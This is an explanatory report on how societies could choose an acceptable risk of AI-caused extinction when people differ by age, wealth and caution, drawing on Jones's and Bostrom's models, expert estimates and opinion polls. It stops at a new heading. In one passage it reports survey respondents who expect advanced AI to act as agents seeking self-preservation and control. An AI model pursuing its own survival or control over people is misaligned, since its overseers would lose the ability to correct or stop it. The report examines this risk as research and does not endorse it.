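# How societies could decide what risk of AI catastrophe to accept when people differ

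## One decision for people who want different things

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could make people much richer and healthier, but many of the researchers who build it think it could also kill everyone. A society has to decide how much of this danger to accept for the benefits. Its members will disagree because they differ in age, wealth, caution, what they stand to gain and what they believe about the technology. Economists, moral philosophers and political theorists have methods for handling such disagreements, but they developed many of them for smaller dangers, such as road traffic and new medicines.

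Here, a catastrophe is an outcome of advanced AI that kills everyone, and a person's acceptable risk is the highest probability of catastrophe at which that person would still prefer to go ahead. People differ in the risk they would accept, but they all face the same risk. Someone who thinks flying is too dangerous can take the train, but staying off computers for life won't protect anyone from an AI catastrophe. If companies build as fast as they can and governments let them, some eight billion people will still share one level of risk, even though nobody chose it.

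That is close to the present situation. A few companies develop the most capable systems, and a few governments could hold them back. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of those companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that competition pressures each company and country not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to slow down together. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. The Trump administration has been unenthusiastic about slowing down. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the reply that "We can't pause" because China won't. Each company and government can therefore say, with some justification, that the level of risk is not its own choice.

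The people who would suffer the harm are mostly somebody else. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 dangers from AI over three rounds. They judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and gave most of the responsibility to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments and regulators. (For a catastrophe in the present sense the split is less clean, since the developers would die too.)

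### Jones's representative person

Economists usually start from a much simpler case, in which nobody disagrees. The standard version comes from *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, working paper 2023, journal version 2024) and uses expected value and utility. The expected value of a gamble is the sum of each outcome's value times its probability, so a 90% chance of 10 and a 10% chance of nothing has an expected value of 9. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for a person, and it need not rise in proportion to money. With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so going from $20,000 a year to $40,000 adds as much as going from $40,000 to $80,000. Jones sets the utility of death at zero.

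Now let the AI run for T years. Consumption rises by a factor of e^(gT), where g is the yearly growth rate, and humanity survives with probability e^(−δT), where δ is the yearly risk of extinction. The representative person picks the T that makes expected utility, e^(−δT) × u(c), as large as possible. The best place to stop is where one more year of growth is worth exactly as much as the life it puts at risk:

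u(c) / (u′(c) × c) = g / δ

Here u′(c) is the extra utility from a little more consumption, so the left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for the United States today, because a year of life is worth roughly $250,000 and a person consumes roughly $40,000 a year. Suppose AI brings 10% growth a year and a 1% yearly risk of extinction, which makes the right side 10. The person then lets the AI run until the value of life has risen from 6 to 10. Under logarithmic utility, that takes a 55-fold rise in consumption, or 40 years of growth at 10%. The chance of surviving those 40 years is e^(−0.4), or 67%, so the paper's best-known result is that a person with a quite ordinary utility function accepts about a one-in-three chance that everyone dies.

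This person chooses to stop at a one-in-three risk, which is lower than the highest risk they would accept. Utility rises from 6 to 10 in the example, so a single take-it-or-leave-it gamble for the same gain would be worth taking at any risk below 40%.

The result is also sensitive to its assumptions. Jones calls the yearly risks "completely made up", and at 2% instead of 1% the right side of the equation drops to 5, below today's 6, so the person never switches the AI on. Changing the utility function matters nearly as much. Economists often use more cautious functions, from a family in which a number γ (gamma) measures how fast extra consumption loses its value. Logarithmic utility is the case γ = 1. At γ = 2, utility has an upper limit however much wealth grows, and the person stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%.

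The person in the model accepts more risk if AI also lengthens lives, because extra years of life do not lose their value the way extra money does. In a second version of the model, where the risk comes all at once, a person with γ = 2 accepts a risk of up to 4.9% for faster growth alone. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 29%.

### What one person cannot show

Jones's formula includes a population of N people, but they are identical, and N cancels out of the answer. The formula is a social welfare function, which turns the welfare of all individuals into one ranking of options. Jones adds up everyone's welfare, and because the people are identical, the sum ranks options exactly as any one of them would. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also ask what risk a single benevolent planner would tolerate. They conclude that a planner with realistic caution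 would pay a great deal to remove even a small risk.

This is a good way to study how growth trades off against survival, but a poor way to study a disagreement. If the whole gain in Jones's logarithmic example goes to half the population, and average consumption still rises 55-fold, that half consumes about 108 times as much as before. Their utility if all goes well is 10.7, which a 67% chance of survival reduces to an expected 7.2, still better than the 6 they have today. The other half gain nothing, so the gamble lowers their expected utility from 6 to 4. For one person from each half, the total falls from 12 to 11.2, whereas it would rise if everyone shared the same average gain equally.

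The model also ignores age. In the version with longer lives, everyone faces the same 1% chance of dying each year, so a newborn and a pensioner can both expect to live another 100 years. The model allows only one degree of caution, γ, for the whole society. If half of the society has γ = 1 and the other half has γ = 2, the first half wants the AI to run for 40 years and the second wants to stop it in the fifth year, and the equation gives no way to choose between them.

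Jones recognizes this, and observes that poor people would accept larger gambles than rich or cautious ones. In an interview for *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, Jones added that the entrepreneurs who design AI may tolerate more risk than the average person does. That would matter little if the average person had a say, but in the model a planner sets T, and the model does not address whether a risk like this one needs the consent of those who bear it.

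Jones mentions another simplification at the end of the paper. The model treats "10% of the population dies" and "a 10% chance that everyone dies" as the same, since each person faces a 10% chance of death either way. If the risk strikes each of 1,000 people independently, it is almost certain that about 100 will die and about 900 will live. If the risk is common, meaning it strikes everyone or no one, there is a 90% chance that all 1,000 live and a 10% chance that all die. The expected number of deaths is 100 in both cases.

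Whether the two cases are equally bad depends on whether we judge them ex ante or ex post. Each person's prospects before the outcome is known (ex ante) are the same in both cases, but how people actually fare (ex post) is very different. Jones concedes that many people feel the two risks should count differently, and that this feeling could justify lower limits than the model gives.

### Roulette and surgery

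Outside economics, people argue about the same choice using analogies, and Russian roulette is a popular one. Bostrom (2026) names Tam Hunt and Roman Yampolskiy (2023) and Stuart Russell (2024) among the writers who use it in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. In the angriest version, the player points the gun at other people. Jacob Coxon, a former researcher at the AI company Anthropic, accused AI companies in September 2026 of "gambling with our lives", as Common Dreams reported.

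Bostrom, a philosopher, thinks humanity is more like a patient with severe heart disease than a player of Russian roulette, who gains nothing by surviving a round and could have stayed healthy by not playing. Without an operation, the patient has perhaps some months to live, with a small risk of death each day that adds up. The operation carries a much higher risk of immediate death but offers many good years if it succeeds. Bostrom argues that the comparison fits because about 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) might cure most of what kills them. The simplest calculation in the paper gives people 40 more years on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 with it if they survive its arrival. Going ahead then lengthens the average life as long as (1 − risk) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%.

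The surgery picture does repair a real fault in the roulette picture, which leaves out the deaths that happen anyway. But look at the patient. The figure of 40 years is roughly world life expectancy at birth minus the median age of the people now alive. It describes nobody in particular. A man of 85 and a girl of five lie on the same operating table, on a date that suits one of them better than the other, and they will both live or both die. An ordinary patient can also refuse. Bostrom grants a good part of this later in the paper, writing that the best timing "is not the same for everyone" and that the old, the sick and the poor have reason to want superintelligence sooner than people who are secure and content. (Bostrom also grants that nobody has full control over the timing.)

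The Russian roulette analogy also leaves out people who disagree, in this case those who would accept the risk. Everyone in front of the gun is supposed to want the player to put it down, but someone with a fatal illness that only much better medicine could cure may want the trigger pulled. Bostrom's analogy has one patient and the roulette analogy has one player, and neither includes the differing opinions of the people around them.

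### How far apart the estimates of the risk lie

People also disagree about how large the risk is. The largest set of answers comes from a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which Kauk (2026) reanalysed in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Of the 1,321 researchers who answered the question, half gave 5% or less. The mean was 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The question covered permanent and severe disempowerment of humanity as well as extinction, so it was broader than catastrophe as this report uses the term.

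Estimates from named individuals are no closer together. Those below come from Scribner's roundup *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the notes to *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026), Growiec and Prettner, and statements quoted in Shendruk's *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026) and The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

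| Who | Estimate | Of what | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "doom" | Scribner |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% | extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | about 50% | extinction, no date | *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* |
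| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | 10–25% | a catastrophic outcome | Scribner |
| Geoffrey Hinton, neural network pioneer | 10–20% | "doom" | Scribner |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | above 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade | Shendruk |
| Neel Nanda, Google DeepMind | at least 10% | extinction | The Jerusalem Post |
| Users of the forecasting site Metaculus | about 3% | AI's share of the risk of extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | Growiec and Prettner |
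| Yann LeCun, AI researcher | below 0.01% | "doom" | Growiec and Prettner |

Some of the spread in estimates arises because people are answering different questions. As Scribner points out, "doom" means extinction to some people and the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control to others, and some estimates cover the next three years while others have no date. Some of the spread is guesswork. The table that Growiec and Prettner compiled lists Hinton's estimate as 50%, but in a television interview in August 2026 Hinton put it at 10–20% and said that anybody who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess". Shendruk objects that no data support the figures and that their precision makes them seem more authoritative than they are. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, mocks the habit of making up a number when a question has too many parts to keep track of.

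These complaints are fair, but a deeper difference would remain even if everyone answered the same careful question. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found two clusters of belief. One group thinks of AI as a tool that people can switch off, while the other expects advanced systems to behave like agents, with their own drives towards self-preservation and control. The least worried experts also knew least about the main ideas of AI safety research. That could mean that people who learn the arguments find them persuasive, or that only worried people look for them. Only one in ten of the invited experts replied, so the survey can't show which explanation is right.

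Doubters are not rare, either. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes a University College London survey that put questions to more than 4,000 AI researchers, and suggests that most are not concerned. Chatbots' answers make opinion about the risk look more uniform than it is. Kauk asked 241 AI models, and the middle 90% of them answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, probably because they echo published polls.

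A decision requires both an estimate of the risk and a limit on how much risk is acceptable. Suppose three people all believe Hubinger's 10%, treat it as a one-off gamble, and expect AI to bring 10% growth but not to extend lives. In Jones's second version, the one with nearly logarithmic utility would accept a risk of up to 35%, and so goes ahead. The other two, with γ at 2 and 3, would accept at most 4.9% and 1.9%, and so refuse. Better forecasts would not settle their disagreement, because they already agree on the odds.

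## How age, wealth and expected gains set one person's acceptable risk

Whether a risk is worth taking depends on what a person has now and what they stand to gain. Let v0 be the value of someone's remaining life without the AI project and v1 its value if the project succeeds, with immediate death at zero. Going ahead at risk p brings v1 with probability 1 − p and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is (1 − p) × v1. The person agrees as long as that is at least v0, which makes the highest risk they would take

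acceptable risk = 1 − v0/v1

The highest risk a person would accept is (v1 − v0)/v1, where v0 is what they have now and v1 is what they would have after success. This is their gain as a share of everything they would then have. A gain of 30 therefore justifies a risk of up to 50% for someone who starts with 30, but only about 9% for someone who starts with 300.

Multiplying both of a person's numbers by ten doesn't change the limit, so we can calculate it without comparing one person's happiness with another's. The limit does depend on where zero is set. The numbers must also be utilities, which means that this person finds a guaranteed 30 as good as a coin flip between 60 and death. The formula covers a single choice between now and never, so it leaves out waiting for safer AI.

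v0 means life without the project, including any progress that would happen anyway, rather than life today. An example from Jones, who applies the same rule to a whole society, shows the difference. With γ at 2, the upper limit on utility is 7, and an average American is now at 6. If living standards would otherwise stay where they are, instant and infinite wealth justifies a risk of 1 − 6/7, or 14%. But Jones assumes that the economy would grow by 2% a year without AI, which halves the acceptable risk to 7.1%.

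### Years of life

Bostrom's limit of 97% is this formula with years of life as the units, 1 − 40/1,400. The general version is

acceptable risk = 1 − (q0 × m1)/(q1 × m0)

where m0 and m1 are the yearly chances of dying before and after, and q0 and q1 measure how good a year of life is. (If the chance of dying stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by it, so 40 years corresponds to 2.5% a year.) If success adds only 20 years, taking the average person from 40 to 60, the limit drops to one third. If those 60 years are also twice as good as present ones, it goes back up to two thirds.

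For an individual, the calculation uses that person's own remaining years instead of the 40. Age affects the acceptable risk most when the medical gain is moderate. Suppose the 85-year-old man in Bostrom's operating-table example has six years left and the five-year-old girl has 75. If success gives both of them 1,400 years, he accepts a risk of 99.6% and she accepts 95%, which is a small difference. If it gives each of them 20 extra years, he accepts 77% and she accepts 21%.

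Older people have reason to accept much more risk from AI if they expect it to extend their lives, but age hardly matters if they expect only faster growth. Jones's limit of 4.9% for faster growth alone, with γ at 2, assumes a 1% yearly chance of death, or about a century left to live. Raising that chance to 10%, or about ten years left, gives a limit of 5.0%. At 20%, the limit falls to 3.7% because much of the growth would come too late. If AI also cut everyone's yearly chance of death to 0.5%, the person who had a century left would accept a 29% risk, and the person who had ten years left would accept 88%.

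Impatience also lowers the limit. Bostrom considers people who value a year of life less the further off it is. If each year counts 3% less than the one before, the limit falls from 97% to 44%, because most of the 1,400 years are too distant to count for much. If each year counts 1.5% less, the limit falls to 61%.

### Five people

The rest of this report applies each collective decision rule to the same imaginary population of five people. The figures are invented and use value units, which measure how good a person's remaining life is to that person.

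| Person | Without AI (v0) | After success (v1) | Gain | Acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, old | 8 | 40 | 32 | 80% |
| B, poor and middle-aged | 30 | 60 | 30 | 50% |
| C, well-off and middle-aged | 35 | 50 | 15 | 30% |
| D, young | 60 | 80 | 20 | 25% |
| E, young, in a country that gains little | 50 | 52 | 2 | 3.8% |

A has little left to lose and expects medicine to restore several decades of life. B would gain almost as much as A but has more to lose. D would gain more than C but accepts less risk, because D has 60 units to lose and C has only 35. E would be nearly as well off as D without AI but would gain almost nothing from it.

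At a risk of 10%, the project is worth 36 to A, 54 to B, 45 to C and 72 to D, which is more than each of them has now. It is worth 46.8 to E, who has 50 now and so refuses. At a risk of 40%, C and D refuse as well.

### Wealth and shares of the gain

Money affects both v0 and v1. With logarithmic utility, the value of life is ln(c/c0), where c is a person's consumption and c0 is the level at which life is no better than death. Each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, so we can measure utility by counting doublings above c0. A person at c/c0 = 4 is two doublings above c0. A third doubling would make up a third of the new total, so this person would accept up to a 33% risk to get it. A person at c/c0 = 64 is six doublings above c0 and would accept up to a 14% risk, or one in seven, for one more.

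Jones also expects this pattern, but the calculation gives both people the same proportional gain, which AI may not do. Suppose the person at 64 owns part of an AI company and expects to become 50 times richer. That adds about 5.6 doublings to the six they already have and justifies a risk of 48%. The owner would then accept more risk than the poor person who expects to double their income, while a poor person who expects no gain would accept none. If AI entrepreneurs do tolerate more risk than other people, it may be because they expect a larger share of the gains, not because they are less cautious. Bostrom adds that some people want to speed up AI for glory or influence, which would raise v1 only for them.

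These percentages depend heavily on c0, and nobody knows its value. With logarithmic utility, Jones's figure of 6 for the average American implies a c0 of about $100 a year. With γ at 2, it implies about $5,700. A large part of humanity lives on less than that, and their lives would absurdly count as worse than death. So a utility function that suits the average American is a poor guide to the risks the world's poor would accept.

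### What people pay to avoid small risks of death

Economists have spent decades measuring how people trade money against danger, mostly for small risks. They look at how much extra dangerous jobs pay, or survey people on what they would pay for a little more safety, and use the results to estimate the value of a statistical life. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) uses $10 million for the United States, meaning a person would pay about $100,000 to avoid a 1% chance of death. This figure is how much a person values their remaining life divided by how much they value one more dollar, so it rises when life gets better or when an extra dollar matters less to them.

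The value of a statistical life rises with income. *Income Elasticities and Global Values of a Statistical Life* (Viscusi and Masterman, 2017) calculates averages of $107,000 for the poorest group of countries and $6.4 million for the richest. The OECD's *Potential VSL adjustment factors* pools 3,870 estimates from 276 studies in 49 countries, though few of the estimates come from poor countries. Most of its results show an income elasticity of 1 or slightly above, within a range of 0.5 to 1.5. An elasticity of 1 means that people with 10% more income put a 10% higher value on their lives.

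Whether the rich accept less risk than the poor depends on what they are offered. If AI gives everyone the same extra $1,000 a year, the poor will accept much more risk for it. If AI raises everyone's income by the same small percentage, rich and poor accept the same risk when the income elasticity of the value of life is exactly 1, because the dollar value of the gain and the dollar value of life then both rise in proportion to income. The poor accept more risk only if the elasticity is above 1. Viscusi and Masterman put it at 0.5 to 0.7 within the United States, which would make richer Americans slightly more willing to gamble for a given percentage gain.

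These studies also bear on the choice of γ, which greatly affects the results of Jones's model. Under Jones's utility functions, the income elasticity equals γ + 1/v, where v is the value of a year of life measured in years of consumption. If v is 6, the elasticity is about 1.2 for logarithmic utility (γ = 1), 2.2 for γ = 2 and 3.2 for γ = 3. The OECD's range fits logarithmic utility but not the more cautious functions with γ = 2 or 3.

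That deserves little weight, though. The OECD also reviews studies that follow one country over time, and their results vary widely, from 0.77 for the Czech Republic to 1.5 to 2 for the United States between 1940 and 1980 and about 3 for repeated surveys in China. All of this evidence concerns small risks and ordinary sums of money, which are very different from a gamble on becoming 55 times richer.

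The evidence on age is weaker. Older people have fewer years to lose but often more money to spend on keeping them, so theory gives no clear prediction. *Adjusting the Value of a Statistical Life for Age and Cohort Effects* (Aldy and Viscusi, 2008) uses American workers' wages to estimate that the value of a statistical life rises from $3.7 million at ages 18 to 24 to $9.7 million at 35 to 44, then falls to $3.4 million at 55 to 62. *Mortality-Risk Valuation and Age* (Krupnick, 2007) reviews 36 survey-based studies and finds them split on whether older people would pay less for safety.

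The US Environmental Protection Agency once tried using lower values of statistical life for older people in some of its air pollution analyses, which set off a row over the "senior discount". Kniesner and Viscusi (2024) call various discounts of this kind arbitrary in *A Tale of the Tails*. The OECD's *Recommended VSL estimates for policy analysis* advises governments to adjust for income but not age.

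None of this shows whether A's remaining life is really worth only 8. The youngest workers in Aldy and Viscusi's data have the most years ahead but one of the lowest values, probably because they have little money. A hospital study that Bostrom cites is more direct because it leaves money out. Researchers asked patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up to spend the rest in excellent health, and more than two thirds would give up a month at most. For those patients, a year in their present state is worth at least 11/12 of a healthy one. An AI that restored their health without lengthening their lives would therefore justify a risk of at most about 8%, so nearly all of A's 80% has to come from extra years.

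### Attitudes to risk

Two people with the same prospects can still have different limits if one is more cautious. Suppose D's 60 and 80 were plain years of life, and D valued years by their square root, so that each extra year adds less than the one before. The limit would then be 1 − √(60/80), or 13% instead of 25%. (In the five-person example the value units already include each person's caution, so D stays at 25%.)

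Some caution of this kind seems normal. Bostrom observes that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, although someone who valued every year equally would be indifferent. He models this caution with a curvature of 0.26, a typical figure from health economics. With that figure, a person would accept at most a 40% risk of death to double their remaining life, and D's limit would be 19%. The curvature matters much less when the potential gain is very large. The limit for going from 40 years to 1,400 drops only from 97% to 93%, and it is still 83% with the square root.

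The best worldwide data on how caution varies come from the Global Preference Survey of 80,000 people in 76 countries, described in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018). Interviewers gave each person five hypothetical choices between a sure payment and a 50% chance of a larger one, and asked how willing they were to take risks in general. The researchers combined the answers into one score.

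Women were more cautious than men by about a fifth of a standard deviation, and they were more cautious in 95% of the countries. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen woman is more cautious than a randomly chosen man only about 55% of the time. The estimates imply a larger difference by age, with a person of 70 more cautious than a person of 20 by nearly 0.6 of a standard deviation. The ten most risk-tolerant countries are all in the Middle East or Africa, but only 9% of the variation is between countries. The rest is between people in the same country, although some of that is measurement error.

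*The Global Variation in Risk and Time Preferences* (Becker, Borner and colleagues, 2026) has since combined several surveys to cover more of the world. The new data cover 116 countries and confirm the patterns for age and sex, according to *The Cultural Geography of Choice*, a summary of the work. Richer people also tend to take more risks than poorer people in the same country, but people in richer countries often take fewer risks than people in poorer ones.

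This complicates the view that the old and the poor would accept more risk. The old have less to lose, which raises the risk they would accept, but they are also more cautious, which lowers it. Within a country, the poor may gain more from each extra dollar and still be less willing to gamble. The surveys can't show which effect is stronger for AI, because their imaginary lotteries involve no loss worse than money. They also can't show whether people weigh risks as expected utility requires, and many may not.

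### What the formula leaves out

Most people care about their families, who would die in a catastrophe too, but this section has so far assumed that people care only about themselves. The OECD reports that parents value reducing a risk to their child up to 4.7 times as much as reducing the same risk to themselves, although it considers the evidence too limited to use in policy.

Suppose A is D's grandparent, and each counts the other's life at half the weight of their own. A's value without AI becomes 8 + 30 = 38, and after success it becomes 40 + 40 = 80, so A's limit falls from 80% to 53%. D's limit rises from 25% to 36%, because D now wants A to have the extra years. Bostrom makes the same point without numbers, and guesses that love for the young and love for the old might roughly cancel out across a population. In this example they don't fully cancel out, but they bring the two limits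 much closer together.

People may also care about descendants who do not exist yet, or about humanity's survival for its own sake. If A puts a value of 40 on humanity continuing, with or without AI, both of A's numbers go up by 40 and the limit falls from 80% to 40%. Adding the same amount to both sides always lowers the limit, because it increases what the person could lose but not what they could gain. In Jones's calculations of how much a country should spend on reducing AI risk, including "modest altruism" (the slides' term) towards future generations raises the average from 8.1% of GDP to 18.4%.

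Someone who cares about the distant future may accept much less risk than others or much more, depending on how much they think future people would gain from AI. In Jones's earlier paper, with γ at 2, giving the future more weight cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI would bring infinite wealth. If AI would also halve the death rate permanently, the same change raises the acceptable risk from 30% to 91%, because every later generation would live longer too.

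## What people say they would accept

Another way is to ask people what risk they would accept. Most opinion polls about AI are little help because they only measure worry. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% of Americans are concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But people can be worried and still think the gains are worth the danger. Those who aren't worried may just think the danger is small. To learn how much risk people would accept, a pollster has to ask what they would give up for more safety or want in return for more risk.

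### Slower AI for more safety

Some American polls do this roughly. In the same Quinnipiac poll, from September 2026, 86% support making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% oppose it. When given four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety, and another 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, also found that Americans want to slow development but not stop it, although they are optimistic about what AI will do for science. In an earlier Fox News poll, which Balara (2025) describes in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, eight in ten voters preferred careful development and two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China.

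Respondents to these questions have to give up very little. "Slower" could mean a delay of six months or 30 years, and they don't have to consider that a medicine might arrive too late. According to Claims Journal's *AI Safety Measures Widely Backed by Most Americans, Poll Finds* (2026), 81% of the Quinnipiac respondents put safety before innovation, and 69% think it is important to stay ahead of China. At least half must therefore want both safety and a lead over China, but the poll doesn't show which they would give up if they had to choose. Another poll, reported in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), gives a hint. About eight in ten Americans call it very or extremely important that the government keeps AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half say the same about competing with China.

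"Safety" also covers more than the catastrophe discussed here. Of the Quinnipiac respondents, 52% worry more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing harm on their own.

### An experiment in seven countries

In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) made 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States choose between safety and innovation. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random.

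Each participant saw nine pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI, with three pairs each about work, policing and war. Each proposal aimed to strengthen either people's safety against AI harms or technological innovation. Either governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally. Participants picked one proposal from each pair and rated both on a seven-point scale. Because the features varied at random, the researchers could separate the effect of a proposal's aim from that of who wrote the rules.

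Participants chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a difference of 12 percentage points. In about 43% of the pairs, both proposals had the same aim, which pulls these figures towards 50%. Where the aims differed, participants must have chosen safety about 60% of the time. The other two features of the proposals mattered only about a quarter as much as the aim.

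That is a clear preference, but a much weaker one than the eight in ten of the American polls. The balanced wording may be one reason, since participants first read a text that described the benefits and the risks at similar length. Inattentive participants, whose choices are close to random, would also have weakened the result. (Lundgren and Tallberg kept them in the main analysis, and checked that the findings held without them.)

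The preference for safety was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States. It was weaker in Brazil and South Africa, modest in India, and too small in China to rule out chance. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people care more about growth in countries that have large AI industries and are at an earlier stage of development. This would fit the idea that people with more to gain accept more risk, but income can't be the whole explanation, because China is richer per person than India or South Africa.

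Within countries, people with high education, high income and a managerial or professional job favoured safety less strongly than everyone else. This is the opposite of what we would expect if poorer people accepted more risk than richer people. They may expect a larger share of the gains, or they may be more willing to take risks, as richer people within a country tend to be. They do not oppose rules as such, since support for regulating AI rises with education, income and age.

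None of the proposals involved a catastrophe or a probability, so the experiment shows the direction of people's preferences but not how much risk they would accept.

### A 1% risk for 20 more years

In the University of Queensland's 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from AI, half of the 933 Australian respondents said they would not accept even a 1% risk of catastrophe in exchange for solving climate change and extending lifespans by 20 years. Michael Noetel, a psychologist at the university, reports this result in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think* (2026).

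The median acceptable risk for this offer is therefore about 1% or lower. The average could be much higher, because the people who did not refuse may have limits of 2% or 50%. Noetel's examples of AI dangers include biological weapons and nuclear strikes, so some respondents may have imagined a disaster that leaves most people alive, which would make their refusal even more cautious than it looks.

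In the survey, 80% of respondents said they would support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to reduce the risk of catastrophe from 5% to 0.5%, and a majority would support even a 50-year delay. Asked whether government should prioritize managing risks or driving innovation, 72% chose managing risks.

In the strictest answer, 94% of respondents expect AI to be at least as safe as commercial flying, where the risk of death is 1 in 30 million per flight and about 150 people die each year. Taken literally, this standard would rule out almost any risk of extinction. To keep expected deaths to 150 a year, the annual probability of a catastrophe that would kill eight billion people could be no more than about 1 in 53 million.

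Noetel compares these answers with estimates from forecasters with good track records, who put the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at between 2% and 12%. Even the lowest figure is twice the risk that half of the respondents refused. But in Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), only 25% of Australians think AI presents a risk of human extinction in the next 20 years. Someone can refuse a 1% risk in a survey and still be happy for AI companies to carry on, because they think the real risk is zero.

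### Why the formulas give higher limits

The formula 1 − v0/v1 gives much higher limits than 1%. It gives 25% for D in the five-person example and 97% for Bostrom's average person. The Australian question is closest to the case of a person who has 40 years left and gains 20 more. That person's limit is one third, even if solving climate change is worth nothing to them. All five people in the example would accept a 1% risk, including E, who gains almost nothing.

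The formula would give a limit below 1% only if 20 extra years and a stable climate were worth less than five months of life to this person. Ordinary caution doesn't explain that, because the limit would still be 18% if the person valued years by their square root. Jones's more cautious functions give limits of 4.9% and 1.9%, but those are for faster growth alone, and the value of additional money falls faster than the value of additional years of life.

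People may doubt the promised gains, but the survey evidence is mixed. Among the Quinnipiac respondents, 53% expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives. But in University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 45% of Americans expect scientific and technical uses of AI to improve the average person's life, and 35% expect them to make it worse. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that most Americans consider the benefits of expert-level and superhuman AI good reasons to develop it. Doubt would also have to be nearly total to explain the Australian answer. A person with 40 years left would refuse a 1% risk only if they thought their chance of gaining the 20 extra years was no more than about 2%.

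Distrust of AI companies is widespread. Only 23% of the Australian respondents trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, and 74% of the Quinnipiac respondents have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Gallup (2026) found that 27% of Americans trust businesses at least somewhat to use AI responsibly. Distrustful people who are told that the risk is 1% may suspect that it is higher, but they would have to suspect that it is above one third to justify refusing 20 extra years.

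The seven-country experiment also counts against distrust as the main cause. People who trusted technology firms were about as likely to support regulation as people who did not. Brazilians slightly preferred that the firms write the rules themselves, but still chose safety over innovation.

Concern for humanity's survival does better because, like A in the last section, it adds the same amount to both sides of the formula and so lowers the limit. To bring the limit down to 1%, the person with 40 years left would have to value humanity's survival at about 1,940 years of their own life, or nearly 50 times what they have left. People who think it would be monstrous to gamble with the human species might well agree with that value, though it sounds extreme. Caring about other people now alive would not lower the limit, because they would get the 20 extra years too.

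The answers about delay also suggest that many people are not thinking only of themselves. Someone who expects to live 1,400 more years if AI succeeds, as in Bostrom's calculation, would get an average of 0.95 × 1,400, or 1,330 years, from going ahead now at a 5% risk. Waiting ten years for the risk to fall to 0.5% would give them about ten ordinary years and then, if they are still alive, an average of 0.995 × 1,400, or 1,393 years. Waiting is better for them only if their chance of dying in those ten years is below about 5%, which is true of healthy young adults but not of most pensioners. If it took 50 years to reduce the risk by the same amount, they would need a 92% chance of living that long, which few adults have.

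A majority of selfish people who expect AI to let them live for centuries would therefore not support a 50-year delay. Either most Australians expect much less from AI than Bostrom does, or they care about people who will live after them, and probably both.

The numbers may also mean little to the people who answer. If 1% and 0.01% both sound like "a small chance that everyone dies", many people would refuse either, and the 1% would only reflect the figure the researchers chose. The delay question is weak evidence against this, since 80% thought a drop from 5% to 0.5% was worth a ten-year delay, but they may have noticed only that the second number was smaller. The researchers could test this by asking one random group about 1% and another about 0.01%.

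Some evidence suggests that people don't treat such probabilities as they would in the rest of their lives. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a poll of 3,008 American voters in which 27% said that AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. Someone who really expected extinction would presumably rank it above issues such as petrol prices, though some voters may think that their vote can't prevent it.

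The wording of the questions matters too. Almost everyone chose a very strict standard in the aviation question, which mentions no benefits. But in the climate and lifespan question, which includes large benefits, half of the respondents did not refuse a risk 300,000 times as high as that of a single flight. If the same people answered both questions, at least four in ten wanted AI to be as safe as flying but did not rule out the 1% gamble. Some of them may have had everyday products in mind when answering the first question. Even so, the aviation figure is a poor guide to what people would accept in return for something they want.

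Concern for humanity's survival and a poor understanding of small probabilities together seem to explain most of the gap. Some people may also have refused because they think nobody has the right to take such a risk, in which case no formula based on their prospects would predict their answer.

### Would people change their minds?

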